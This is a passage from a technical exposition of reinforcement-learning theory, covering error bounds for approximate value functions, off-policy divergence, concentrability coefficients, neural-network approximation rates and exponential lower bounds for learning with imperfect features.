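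The theorem bounds the average error, but the policy-loss bounds depend on the worst-case error. If the average error is e, a state that the policy visits a fraction p of the time can have an error of up to e/√p. For a state visited once in 10,000 steps, this is 100 times the average error.

The theorem also covers only a fixed policy, whereas SARSA(0) changes its policy as it learns. In *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, Gordon proved that SARSA(0)'s weights may oscillate but must stay in a bounded region. This prevents its estimates from growing without limit, but the resulting policies may still be poor.

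Value estimates can also diverge when the approximator is nonlinear, even on the policy's own data. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy construct a three-state process with no rewards and an approximator whose estimates trace out a spiral as its single weight grows. Looking ahead shrinks and rotates the estimate, but the nearest point on the spiral is further from the origin than before, so the estimates grow without limit. They call this approximator somewhat contrived and leave open whether neural networks can diverge in the same way.

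### Divergence on data from another policy

Learning systems often train on data from a policy other than the one they evaluate, such as an older version of the system or a human expert. This is called off-policy training.

If all rewards are zero in the same two states, with estimates w and 2w, the true values are zero and w = 0 represents them perfectly. If the data contain only transitions from state 1 to state 2, each update has δ = γ × 2w − w = (2γ − 1)w, so it multiplies w by 1 + α(2γ − 1). When γ is above 1/2, this factor exceeds 1 and w grows without bound. Hanna, in lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin, starts from w = 10 with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1. The first update raises w to 10.98, and after 100 updates it is about 115,000.

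Each update moves the estimate for state 1 toward its target, but it also raises the target by nearly twice as much. Data from the policy itself would include transitions from state 2 back to state 1. For those transitions, the estimate is 2w and the target is γw, and the updates lower w by more than the others raise it.

Less extreme data can also cause trouble. The following table restores the reward of 1 in state 1 and shows where the weight settles, on average, for different mixtures of the two transitions:

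| Share of updates from state 1 | Final w | Estimates (true values 50.3 and 49.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the policy's own share) | 0.96 | 0.96 and 1.92 |
| 60% | 2.7 | 2.7 and 5.5 |
| 67% | 67 | 67 and 134 |
| 67.3% | 673 | 673 and 1,346 |
| 70% | diverges | – |

The weights diverge once the share exceeds about 67.33 per cent. Just below this threshold they converge, but the resulting estimates can be wrong by any amount. Convergence alone is therefore not evidence of accuracy when the data come from another policy.

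Hanna suggests that off-policy training may be safe if the two policies are similar, and in this example a moderate mismatch does no harm. But no degree of similarity is safe for every problem. In their shorter conference paper, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy report that for any sampling distribution other than the policy's own, TD learning diverges for some process and set of features.

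Leemon Baird's 1995 example shows that richer features and more even data need not help. The textbook version has seven states, eight weights and no rewards. The policy under evaluation always moves to the seventh state, while the data cover all seven states equally. The value estimate for each of the first six states is twice that state's own weight plus a shared weight, w₈. The estimate for the seventh is w₇ + 2w₈. These features can represent any value function on the seven states.

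All weights start at 1 except w₇, which starts at 10. The first six states then have estimates of 3 and the seventh has an estimate of 12. The target for each of the first six is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88, so δ = 8.88. For the seventh state, δ is only −0.12. The six large errors all increase w₈, which counts double in the seventh state. One pass through the states with α = 0.01 raises the six estimates from 3 to 3.9 and the seventh from 12 to 13.1, so the target rises faster than the estimates. This happens without any sampling noise. Small gradient steps diverge here, although refitting the weights completely in each round would converge because the features leave no fitting error.

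Textbooks call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the deadly triad. According to Hanna, there are no general stability results for the simplest methods that combine all three, including the widely used Q-learning algorithm.

Several modified algorithms avoid the divergence. Gradient-TD methods train a second set of weights to correct the direction of the updates. Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015) instead change how strongly each state's update counts, which makes the expected update stable with only one set of weights. Bertsekas notes that TD(λ) regains the contraction property under any weighting of the states if λ is close enough to 1.

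Yao (2023) writes in *Baird Counterexample is Solved* that gradient-TD methods still converge very slowly on Baird's example. Penalising large weights fails in some off-policy problems, where the estimate is worse than guessing zero for every state, whatever the size of the penalty.

### Aggregation

Another approach is to restrict the approximator so that it preserves the worst-case contraction. Aggregation, introduced in the previous section, does this by giving all states in a group the same estimate. It uses one feature per group, which equals 1 for states in that group and 0 for all others.

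To update a group's estimate, the method computes a one-step lookahead value for each member and takes a weighted average of the results. The designer chooses the weights, which must be non-negative and add up to 1. Averaging cannot increase the largest difference between two estimates, so each round still shrinks it by at least the factor γ. This guarantee holds for any such weights, whereas the one for TD learning requires the policy's own distribution.

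Bertsekas gives a short proof of the error bound from the previous section, σ/(1 − γ), where σ is the largest difference in true optimal value within a group. The proof starts with an estimate for each group equal to its lowest true value plus σ/(1 − γ). One round of looking ahead and averaging gives at most the group's average true value plus γσ/(1 − γ). The average is at most σ above the lowest value, so the result is no higher than the starting estimate. Further rounds cannot raise it, so the solution is at or below the starting estimate. The same argument in reverse gives the lower limit.

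No estimate that is constant within groups can have a worst-case error below σ/2. Aggregation's worst-case error is therefore at most 2/(1 − γ) times the best possible, or 200 times for γ = 0.99. Bertsekas describes the upper bound on aggregation's error as typically conservative and wrote in 2018 that no example was known where it is tight.

In the three-state world with γ = 0.9, suppose that A and B form one group and C forms another. The true values of A, B and C are 8.1, 9 and 10, so σ = 0.9 and the bound is 9. If A and B have equal averaging weights, the estimate for their group is 8.45, and the error is at most 0.55. If A has all the weight, the estimate falls to 3, and the error at B is 6.

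Even the accurate estimate leads to a bad policy. Because A and B have the same estimate, moving from A to B appears to achieve nothing, while staying in A earns 0.3. The greedy policy therefore stays in A forever and loses 5.1. Groups should be small enough that progress toward a goal means moving to a different group.

In 1995, Geoffrey Gordon extended the idea to averagers, a broader class of approximators that estimate each state's value as a fixed average of values at selected states. They include nearest-neighbour methods and interpolation. The factor of 2/(1 − γ) holds for them too, relative to the best estimate that the averaging leaves unchanged. Guestrin and colleagues point out that the designer must fix the averaging weights in advance, so an averager does not generally minimise the worst-case error.

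### Approximate linear programming

Linear programming minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear inequalities. It can find V* because V* is the smallest function that satisfies

V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ × average of V(s′)

for every state s and action a. Applying the Bellman operator to a function that satisfies these inequalities can only lower it, and repeated application leads to V*. Any such function therefore lies at or above V* in every state.

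The approximate version, which Schweitzer and Seidmann proposed in 1985, replaces V with a weighted sum of features, so the only variables are the k feature weights. It minimises an average of the estimates over states, and the designer chooses how much each state counts. This choice makes no difference in the exact version, but in the approximate version it determines where the estimate is most accurate.

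Daniela de Farias and Benjamin Van Roy showed in 2003 that if one of the features is a constant, this method's average error is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the smallest worst-case error that any weights can achieve. Raising the estimate that has this smallest error, ε, by (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ) everywhere gives an estimate that satisfies all the inequalities and is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) above V*. The linear program selects the estimate with the lowest average among those that satisfy the inequalities, so its average error is also at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

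With a constant and the position as features, the smallest worst-case error in the three-state world is 0.025, and the bound on the linear program's average error is 0.5. If all states count equally, the linear program gives estimates of 8.18, 9.09 and 10. Their average error is about 0.06, and the greedy policy is optimal. However, Guestrin and colleagues note that the method does not guarantee a good greedy policy in general, since the bound limits only the average error.

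The program also poses a computational problem because, although it has few variables, it has one inequality for every combination of state and action. For a network of 40 computers, each working or failed, where an administrator can reboot one machine or do nothing, the program would have about 4.5 × 10¹³ inequalities.

### Computing the largest residual in factored problems

In such a network, each machine's next state depends on only a few others. Problems with this structure are called factored. Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr proposed approximating the value functions of factored problems with features that each depend on a few variables, and suggested using the structure to compute the largest Bellman residual. Guestrin and colleagues developed an efficient way to do this.

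Suppose that four machines form a chain in which each one affects the next. Every working machine earns a reward of 1 per step, γ = 0.9, and the policy never reboots anything. The estimate to be checked is 5 points per working machine. The difference between the one-step update and the estimate is then a sum of four terms, one per machine. Each term depends only on the machine and the one before it:

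| Previous machine | This machine | Chance of working next | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| working | working | 0.9 | 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 5 − 5 = 0.05 |
| failed | working | 0.5 | 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 5 − 5 = −1.75 |
| working | failed | 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.09 × 5 = 0.405 |
| failed | failed | 0.05 | 0.9 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.225 |

The first machine has no predecessor but behaves as if it had a working one. The residual is the absolute value of this sum, so finding its maximum requires computing both the lowest and highest possible sums.

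Variable elimination finds them one machine at a time. Only the fourth term depends on machine 4. If machine 3 works, the lowest possible value of that term is 0.05, and if machine 3 has failed, it is −1.75. These two numbers replace machine 4 in the rest of the calculation. The next step adds them to the third term and minimises over machine 3, and so on:

| Machines included | Lowest sum if the previous machine works | Lowest sum if it has failed |
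|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | −1.75 |
| 3 and 4 | −1.345 | −1.70 |
| 2 to 4 | −1.295 | −3.095 |
| 1 to 4 | −2.69 | – |

The lowest sum, −2.69, occurs when machines 1 and 3 have failed and machines 2 and 4 work. The same procedure with maxima gives a highest sum of 1.08, so the largest residual in magnitude is 2.69. The estimate is therefore within 2.69/(1 − 0.9) = 26.9 of this policy's true value in every state. This guarantee is weak because no value can exceed 40, but the largest residual is exact and finding it required no sampling. For a chain of 100 machines, which has about 10³⁰ states, elimination would need only about 400 sums for each of the two searches.

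The same technique can improve the estimate. Guestrin and colleagues replace the exponentially long list of inequalities in a linear program with a short, equivalent list that follows the elimination steps. Solving the program then gives the feature weights that minimise the largest residual. In the chain, an estimate of 14.8 plus 1.79 per working machine reduces the largest residual to 1.16 and the error bound to 11.6.

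The technique also makes approximate linear programming feasible for large networks. For a ring of machines, the size of the new program grows with the square of the number of machines, whereas the original grows exponentially. With only four machines, the new program is larger, with 204 constraints instead of 80. In experiments by Guestrin and colleagues, approximate policy iteration tended to find better policies with the same features, but linear programming took little enough computation to allow more features.

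All of this requires known transition probabilities, and each variable's next value must depend on only a few others. The reward and the estimate must each be a sum of terms that involve only a few variables. Checking a greedy policy also requires each action to directly affect only a few variables. The policy then reduces to an ordered list of rules such as "if machine 2 has failed and machine 1 works, reboot machine 2", and elimination can handle each rule separately.

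The connections between variables must also be sparse. Eliminating a variable creates a table over all the remaining variables that share a term with it. In a chain, this is always a single variable, but in a densely connected problem the tables can become exponentially large. Their size depends on the order of elimination. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in all cases, and some problems have no good order.

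Even when a problem has all these properties, its true value function usually isn't a sum of local terms, because effects spread through the network over time. Some misspecification therefore remains, but the computed residual bounds the resulting error. A neural-network critic for Go or text usually lacks the required structure. Its output depends on the whole board or text, so eliminating even the first variable would require a table over nearly all the others.

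## Bounds from average error, and what they say of neural networks

Training a value function minimises its average error on the data, but nearly all the bounds on policy loss so far assume a worst-case error. Munos (2003), in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration*, argued that this mismatch leaves the classical bounds with few practical applications, and derived bounds from average errors.

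A direct conversion like the one in the previous section is possible but very loose. If the data cover N states evenly, the worst-case error can be up to √N times the root-mean-square (RMS) error. For the 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal Go positions, that factor is about 10⁸⁵. Munos obtained a better conversion by considering which states the system can reach.

### The concentrability coefficient

The loss from a given starting state is at most 2γ/(1 − γ)² times a weighted average of the errors in states the system might visit later. The classical proof replaces this average with the largest error. *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration* (Munos, 2007) keeps the average and compares the distribution of later states with the distribution of the training data.

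Let μ(y) be the share of state y in the data. For each number of steps m, define

c(m) = max of [probability of being in y after m steps] / μ(y)

where the maximum is over all states y and all sequences of policies. The concentrability coefficient is a weighted average of these ratios:

C = (1 − γ)² × [c(1) + 2γc(2) + 3γ²c(3) + …]

The weights add up to 1, and for γ = 0.99 they peak at about 100 steps. C is never below 1, and it is infinite if some policy can reach a state that the data never contain. With errors measured by their squares, the limit after many rounds is

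RMS loss over starting states ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ)² × √C × ε

For approximate value iteration, ε is the largest RMS fitting error in any round. For approximate policy iteration, it is the largest RMS Bellman residual of the estimate for the current policy. The factor √C appears because the mean squared error over later states is at most C times the mean squared error over the data.

With C = 1, this is the worst-case limit with an RMS error in place of the maximum error. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² remains, but as in the worst-case theory, it improves to 1/(1 − γ) if the policies converge. *Performance Bounds for λ Policy Iteration* (Scherrer, 2007) includes this result.

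### Three examples

The best case is a world where every action leads to a uniformly random state. If the data and starting states are also uniformly distributed, C and every c(m) equal 1. The same holds if every policy permutes the states, because a uniform distribution then stays uniform.

Munos's chain has N states in a row, with a reward of 1 in each of the two end states. Each attempt to move left or right succeeds 90 per cent of the time. A policy that always moves left concentrates probability in the first state, but after m steps that probability is at most 1 + 0.9m times the state's share of uniform data. For γ = 0.9, C is therefore at most 18.1 for a chain of any length.

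Suppose this chain has a million states and the approximator fits a straight line to the values. The constant 0.5 minimises the worst-case error in each round. That error is 0.5, so the classical limit on the loss is 90, although no policy can earn more than 10. Least squares has an RMS error of 0.0014, and the new limit is about 1.1. The average loss can be this small because very few states are close enough to an end to earn much.

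The coefficient C becomes very large in a chain where progress is easy to undo. Suppose the states are numbered from 0 to 20. "Advance" moves up one state, or stays in state 20, while "back" returns to state 0. If the data come from a policy that picks actions at random, each state up to 19 is half as common as the one before, and state 20 makes up about one millionth of the data. A policy that always advances reaches state 20 after 20 steps and stays there. The ratio c(m) doubles with each step until it reaches 2²⁰, and for γ = 0.99, C is about 1.03 million. The RMS error would have to be about 1,000 times smaller than in the benign case to give the same guarantee. Adding ten more states would multiply C by about 1,000.

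Data that covered the 21 states evenly would reduce C to at most 21. C therefore depends on the data as well as the problem, and collecting more data with the same random policy would not lower it.

### Which errors count most

*Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, 2010) replaces the largest ratio with the RMS ratio over the data. Suppose a policy spends 1 per cent of its time in states that it visits 1,000 times as often as the data do, and otherwise matches the data. The older analysis multiplies the error by √1,000, or about 32, whereas the RMS ratio is about 3.3.

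For a policy that drifts to one end of a 1,000-state chain, the RMS ratio approaches √1,000, while the largest ratio approaches 1,000. The older bound uses the square root of the largest ratio and the new one uses the RMS ratio itself, so both multiply the error by about 32. Farahmand and colleagues put the general improvement at a factor of N^(1/4), but their theorem does not give that improvement when the policy ends up in a single state.

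They also show that the influence of an error fades exponentially over later rounds, so it is better to use more data in the last rounds. In a test on a 100-state chain, using value iteration with a table, a schedule that increased the number of samples over time ended with a smaller error than a constant schedule with almost the same total number of samples. They add that their coefficients, like the earlier ones, are difficult to compute for general problems.

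### Four policy iteration schemes

The maximum in c(m) covers every sequence of policies, including many that no learning system would follow. Scherrer compared four schemes to see which need such a broad condition. In his analysis, ε is the average gap between the best available lookahead score and the selected action's score, over the states used for training.

Approximate policy iteration switches completely to the new greedy policy in each round. Conservative policy iteration, which Sham Kakade and John Langford proposed in 2002, takes smaller steps:

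1. Run the current policy from starting states drawn from a chosen distribution.
2. Find a policy that is nearly greedy on the states visited.
3. Follow this new policy with a small probability α and the old one otherwise.
4. Stop when the estimated improvement becomes too small.

When the procedure stops, changing a single action can gain little on average. The remaining loss is the sum of these one-action gains along the best policy's path. The guarantee therefore depends only on C*, the largest ratio of the discounted share of time the best policy spends in a state to that state's probability under the chosen distribution.

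Policy search by dynamic programming builds a plan backward. It learns a policy for the last step, then one for the step before, and so on, and it keeps them all. Non-stationary policy iteration, introduced earlier, rotates through only the last m policies. The table gives the order of magnitude of each guarantee, which is the product of the coefficient, the horizon factor and ε:

| Scheme | Coefficient | Horizon factor | Rounds | Policies stored |
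|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate policy iteration | C, over all policies | 1/(1 − γ)² | log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) | 1 |
| Conservative policy iteration | C* | 1/(1 − γ)² | 1/ε² | one per round |
| Policy search by dynamic programming | C* × log(1/ε) | 1/(1 − γ)² | log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) | one per round |
| Non-stationary policy iteration | a variant of C, over all policies | 1/((1 − γ)(1 − γᵐ)) | log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) | m |

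Policy search by dynamic programming has a second guarantee with a horizon factor of only 1/(1 − γ). The coefficient in this guarantee compares the best policy with the data separately at each step and is at least as large as C*. Non-stationary policy iteration comes close to this guarantee as m grows.

The algorithms' running times differ enormously. In *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, Scherrer (2013) shows that for γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, about 920 rounds are enough for approximate policy iteration, while the upper limit for conservative policy iteration is 7.1 billion. Policy search by dynamic programming needs about 990 rounds, but it also has to store about 990 policies.

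The coefficients can differ just as much. If N actions in the starting state each lead to a different state, at least one of those states makes up no more than 1/N of the data, so c(1) is at least N whatever the data. C*, by contrast, is 1 if the data are distributed like the best policy's visits. In the chain with 21 states, C* is about 860,000 for random data but 1 for data from an expert who always advances. Conservative steps therefore help only if someone can supply data from roughly the states the best policy visits.

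Scherrer also ran the schemes on about 800 random problems with 50 to 200 states. Approximate policy iteration varied most and tended to perform worst, while policy search by dynamic programming gave the best results overall. Rotating 30 policies did nearly as well. The original conservative scheme took several million iterations on one 100-state problem, so he used faster variants instead. The differences tended to vanish when transitions were more random, as expected from the coefficients. His theoretical comparison assumes that every scheme achieves the same ε, although their fitting problems may not be equally hard.

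### How network error grows with dimension

None of these bounds shows how small ε can be. *Approximate Modified Policy Iteration* (Scherrer, Gabillon and colleagues, 2012) divides the fitting error into misspecification and statistical error. Neural networks also introduce optimisation error.

On misspecification, *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* cites a theorem by Dmitry Yarotsky on ReLU networks, which use the nonlinear function max(x, 0). If the target function has d inputs between 0 and 1 and bounded derivatives up to order s, a network with W weights can approximate it with a worst-case error of order W^(−s/d), up to logarithmic factors.

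We can explain the exponent with a simpler method that divides the input space into small cubes of side h and fits a polynomial of degree s − 1 in each. The error is of order hˢ, and there are h^(−d) cubes. With s = 2, halving the error requires dividing h by √2. In 100 dimensions, this multiplies the number of cubes by (√2)¹⁰⁰ = 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

Statistical error grows in a similar way. When a network learns such a function from n noisy examples, the best general rate for the RMS error is n^(−s/(2s + d)), again up to logarithms. For s = 2, halving each error requires the following increases:

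| Inputs d | Times as many weights | Times as many examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 32 | 128 |
| 100 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1,000 | 3.3 × 10¹⁵⁰ | 1.3 × 10¹⁵¹ |

A Go board has 361 points, so smoothness alone cannot explain why value networks for Go work, and the functions they learn must have additional structure. Andrew Barron proved a theorem in which that structure is a limit on how strongly the function varies at high frequencies. The RMS error of a network with one hidden layer then falls as one over the square root of the number of neurons, so halving the error takes four times as many neurons in any dimension. The constant factor in the error can still grow rapidly with dimension.

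The optimisation error is the hardest to control, and many analyses assume it is zero. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* also presents theorems that cover all three errors at once, but they concern many small networks trained in parallel with a modified form of gradient descent. Other theorems limit the size of the weights instead of their number, which allows more weights than examples. Bounds based on compressing a trained network take a similar approach.

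### A theorem for fitted Q-iteration

A Q-function gives the value of taking a particular action in a state and acting optimally afterwards. Deep Q-learning, which became known for playing Atari games, trains a network to approximate it. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning*, analyse a simplified version called neural fitted Q-iteration. Each round works as follows:

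1. Draw n independent transitions from a fixed distribution.
2. For each transition, compute the target r + γ × (the old network's highest score in the next state).
3. Fit a new ReLU network to these targets by least squares.

Independent draws stand in for the replay memory from which deep Q-learning samples past transitions. Keeping the old network fixed during each round corresponds to its separate target network. After K rounds, the average loss of the greedy policy is at most

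constant × φγ/(1 − γ)² × n^(−s/(2s + d)) + 4γᴷ⁺¹R/(1 − γ)²

Here, φ is a concentrability coefficient based on RMS ratios, R is the largest absolute reward, and the constant includes logarithmic factors and the number of actions. This form of the bound applies to targets with smoothness s in d dimensions.

The second term is the remaining influence of the initial network. For γ = 0.99 and R = 1, it falls below 1 after about 1,050 rounds. The first term can stay large even with enormous amounts of data. With s = 2, d = 100, and both φ and the constant set to 1, it would still be about 290 with 10⁸⁰ transitions per round, although no discounted total exceeds 100.

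Fan and colleagues also allow targets built from simpler functions. If each simpler function depends on only a few variables, that number replaces d. With four variables and s = 2, the error falls as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many transitions.

The theorem makes the demanding assumption that applying the Bellman operator to any network in the class gives a function in the smooth class. Smoothness of the optimal Q-function alone is not enough. Random transitions can help, since averaging over next states smooths the targets. The theorem also requires sparse networks, in which most weights are zero, and an exact best fit in each round.

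*Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (Xie and Jiang, 2021) requires only that the optimal Q-function be in the class or close to it, but it needs a stricter concentrability condition, based on single transitions. The method compares candidate functions in pairs. The number of transitions it needs grows as C²/(δ⁴(1 − γ)⁸), where δ is the permitted loss as a fraction of the highest possible value. For γ = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and C = 1, this is 10²⁰ before constants and logarithms. Comparing every pair also takes too much computation for training a network, though the method can help choose among a few trained networks.

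### Very wide networks

Another line of theory avoids the optimisation problem by studying networks so wide that training hardly moves any single weight. The output then changes almost linearly with the weights, so the network behaves like a linear approximator whose features are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight at the start of training. The inner product of two states' features is the neural tangent kernel, K(s, s′), which measures how much a training step on one state changes the estimate for the other. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) shows that this kernel stays constant under TD learning as the width goes to infinity.

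Qi Cai and colleagues used this idea in 2019 to analyse TD learning for a fixed policy with a two-layer ReLU network. On the policy's own data, the mean squared distance from the linear fixed point falls as 1/√T over T updates, apart from an error that vanishes as the network gets wider. According to *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026), Pan Xu and Quanquan Gu proved a 1/√T rate for deep Q-learning in 2020, also for sufficiently wide networks.

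Wide networks can still diverge when they learn from another policy's data. Suppose the data contain only transitions from s to s′. Each update changes the estimate for s in proportion to K(s, s) and its target in proportion to γK(s′, s). If γK(s′, s) is larger than K(s, s), the target moves faster than the estimate and learning diverges. The single feature from the previous section, equal to 1 in s and 2 in s′, gives K(s, s) = 1 and γK(s′, s) = 2γ, so the threshold is again γ = 1/2.

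A constant kernel also means that the network never learns new features, though learning them is the main reason to use a neural network. *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (2026) proves finite-sample guarantees for ReLU networks whose features do change. Updating the features with TD gives strictly better predictions than training only the last layer on the same data and targets. Even an imperfect estimate for later stages can create useful features for earlier stages that have no reward of their own. The guarantee holds up to shifts that are the same for every action, which do not affect the choice of action.

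Other recent work relaxes individual assumptions:

- *Finite Sample Analysis of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (2025) no longer requires that no feature be a combination of the others. A network with more weights than states always violates that condition in its linear form, but the paper leaves the extension to neural networks for future work.
- *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions* (2026) replaces the classical coefficient with a limit B on how much one transition can amplify an error. The influence of the initial estimate is then at most of order (γB)ᴹ after M rounds. For γ = 0.99, this shrinks only if B is below about 1.01.
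- *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) separates the errors due to replayed data, imperfect targets and changes in the policy. It still needs concentrability to relate the replayed data to the states that matter for evaluation.

### Which assumptions language models meet

For a language model's critic, where each action is the choice of a token, the main assumptions compare with practice as follows:

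| Assumption | Language-model critic |
|---|---|
| Finitely many actions | Met, since the vocabulary is finite |
| Bounded rewards | Met if developers clip the scores |
| γ below 1 | Usually not met, although every response ends |
| Independent samples from a fixed distribution | At best partly met: prompts can be independent, but tokens in one response are not, and the policy changes |
| Smooth targets | Unproven; adding the word "not" can reverse the quality of an answer |
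| Sparse ReLU network, fitted exactly | Not met by standard transformers and training methods |
| Features that stay fixed during training | Not met in pretraining, and not guaranteed in later training |

Concentrability over all policies fails by a huge margin. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible 1,000-token responses, so any data distribution gives at least one of them a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶⁹⁹ or less. Some policy writes that response with certainty, so the largest ratio of policy probability to data probability is at least about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹.

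A condition on a single policy is much easier to meet. If a new policy makes each token at most 1 per cent more likely than the policy that generated the data does, it makes any 1,000-token response at most 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times more likely. With a limit of 0.1 per cent, the ratio is at most about 2.7. Developers can measure these ratios for two policies they have, and the same kind of ratio matters for the data used to train a reward model. But C* compares the data with the best policy, and nobody knows the probability that policy would give any particular response.

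## Impossibility results for good but imperfect features

The upper bounds so far start from an estimate of known accuracy or assume data that cover the states a policy might reach. A learner may have neither, only a list of features and a guarantee that, for every policy, some choice of weights gives the values to within a small error in every state. This guarantee is not enough to find a good policy in a reasonable number of trials. The results below concern the number of trials, not computing time, so faster computers would not help.

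### A secret leaf in a tree

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that with d features and H steps, a worst-case error of order √(H/d) leaves some problems that need exponentially many trials. Their example has two actions and no randomness, and the learner knows where every action leads. They build it as follows:

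1. **Hide the reward.** The states form a binary tree with H levels, and each trial is one walk from the root to a leaf. One secret leaf pays 1 and all others pay 0. With 50 levels, there are 2⁴⁹, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴, leaves.
2. **Choose the features.** Give each state a random vector of length 1. In three dimensions, only three directions can be at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension. With 8 ln(n)/ε² dimensions, n random vectors have a chance of at least one half that no two of them have an inner product above ε in size. Using a separate block of coordinates for each action doubles the number of features to about 11H/ε².
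3. **Choose the weights.** At each level, only one combination of state and action leads toward the secret leaf. Use its feature vector as the weights for that level. The linear model then predicts 1 for this combination, which is correct, and between −ε and ε for all others, whose true value is 0. For a policy that reaches the leaf from there with probability p, multiply the weights by p.

The model therefore errs by at most ε everywhere, for every policy. With 50 levels and ε = 0.1, this accuracy requires about 55,000 features. Yet a learner needs about 5 × 10¹⁴ trials to find the rewarded leaf with 90 per cent probability, because each failed trial rules out only one leaf. The features don't narrow the search, since they would be equally accurate wherever the reward was.

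This is consistent with the earlier bounds on policy loss. Anyone who knew the right weights could act greedily on them and reach the leaf at once, but finding them is hard. Munos's bound also holds, but the concentrability coefficient is very large for any data distribution because there are so many leaves.

Representing the best policy exactly doesn't help either. In the same tree, a single feature equal to +1 for left and −1 for right can represent that policy, with one weight per level to select the correct turn. The learner still has to discover 49 turns from a reward that appears only when all of them are right. A single expert demonstration would reveal them all, which is why Du and colleagues note that imitation can need exponentially fewer samples than reinforcement learning.

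Learning can also be efficient under other assumptions. If the features represent the optimal values exactly and the system is deterministic, a polynomial number of trials is enough. With approximate features, a learner can succeed if it can start from states representative of those the best policy visits.

### Are the features informative?

Du and colleagues argue that their example is not pathological, because almost any random choice of features produces a hard problem. But Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, conclude that these features contain no information about the reward, since someone could generate them before deciding where to put it. Given enough features, even useless ones can approximate such a reward function to within ε.

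Small error with few features is a different case, because useless features cannot achieve it. Van Roy and Dong study a simpler problem in which, in each trial, the learner picks one action from a large set and sees its reward, between 0 and 1. If ε√d is at most 1/100, a learner can find an action whose reward is within 1/4 of the best in at most 3d ln(1 + 1/(dε²)) trials. With 100 features accurate to within 0.001, that is about 2,800 trials, however many actions there are. Useless features can hide one rewarding action among 5.6 × 10¹⁴ only if ε√d is at least 16.5.

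### The ε√d threshold

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, show that a learner can always achieve a loss of order ε√d with few queries, where a query means trying one action and seeing its reward. The method has three steps:

1. Use the features to select at most 4d ln(ln d) + 16 actions that are spread out in the feature space.
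2. Query each of them once and fit the weights by weighted least squares.
3. Pick the action with the highest predicted reward.

The prediction for any action is a weighted sum of the observed rewards. A 1960 theorem by Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz guarantees that the observed actions can be chosen so that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most √(2d). Each observed reward can differ from the best linear model by up to ε, so these differences contribute at most ε√(2d) to the prediction error. The linear model's own error at the action adds up to another ε. The action with the highest prediction can therefore have a reward lower than the best action's by up to twice this total, or 2ε(1 + √(2d)).

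With 100 features and ε = 0.01, the method needs at most 627 queries and loses at most about 0.30. With 10,000 features and the same ε, it needs at most about 89,000 queries, but the bound on its loss is 2.85, which is vacuous if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The same paper gives a lower limit on the number of queries by hiding a smaller reward. If the secret action pays only 0.1, an error of 0.01 is a tenth of the reward, which allows useless features to cover many more actions. In general, for some set of features, guaranteeing a loss below Δ takes an average of at least ½ exp((d − 1)ε²/(8Δ²)) queries. For ε = 0.01 and d = 10,000, this gives:

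| Loss to stay below | Queries that some problem requires |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 134,000 |
| 0.05 | 2.6 × 10²¹ |
| 0.02 | 2.5 × 10¹³⁵ |

Halving the permitted loss quadruples the exponent, so the query requirement soon becomes impossible to meet. Here ε√d equals 1, which is the whole range of rewards. For losses between about 0.2 and 1, neither theorem determines how many queries are necessary.

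The factor √d doesn't appear in ordinary prediction. Lattimore and colleagues point out that if the test examples come from the same distribution as the training data, the mean squared error after n examples is of order d/n + ε². If only one action in 10¹⁴ has a nonzero reward, a model that predicts 0 for every action would have a tiny average error. But the learner is looking for the action with the highest reward, and the model may be wrong about that action.

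For reinforcement learning over many steps, Lattimore and colleagues combine the same selection method with policy iteration. The loss is then of order ε√d/(1 − γ)² if the features approximate the values of all policies and the learner can start a simulator in any state. They believe the factor 1/(1 − γ)² cannot be improved.

They were only modestly optimistic that assuming few relevant features would remove the √d. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (Dong and Yang, 2023) finds that the assumption does help. If only s of the d features have non-zero weights, a learner can reach a loss of order ε with about (d/ε)^s queries. For s = 2 in the example with 10,000 features, this is around 10¹² queries before constants, still too many for most purposes. Reaching a loss of order sε takes only a polynomial number of queries, but if the loss must grow more slowly than s,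 the number of queries must grow exponentially with s.

### Exact features and a simulator

Some of this difficulty remains even without approximation error. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved an exponential lower bound for a planner that knows the features and knows that some weights give the optimal action values exactly. The bound holds even though the planner can query a simulator for the result of any action in any state.

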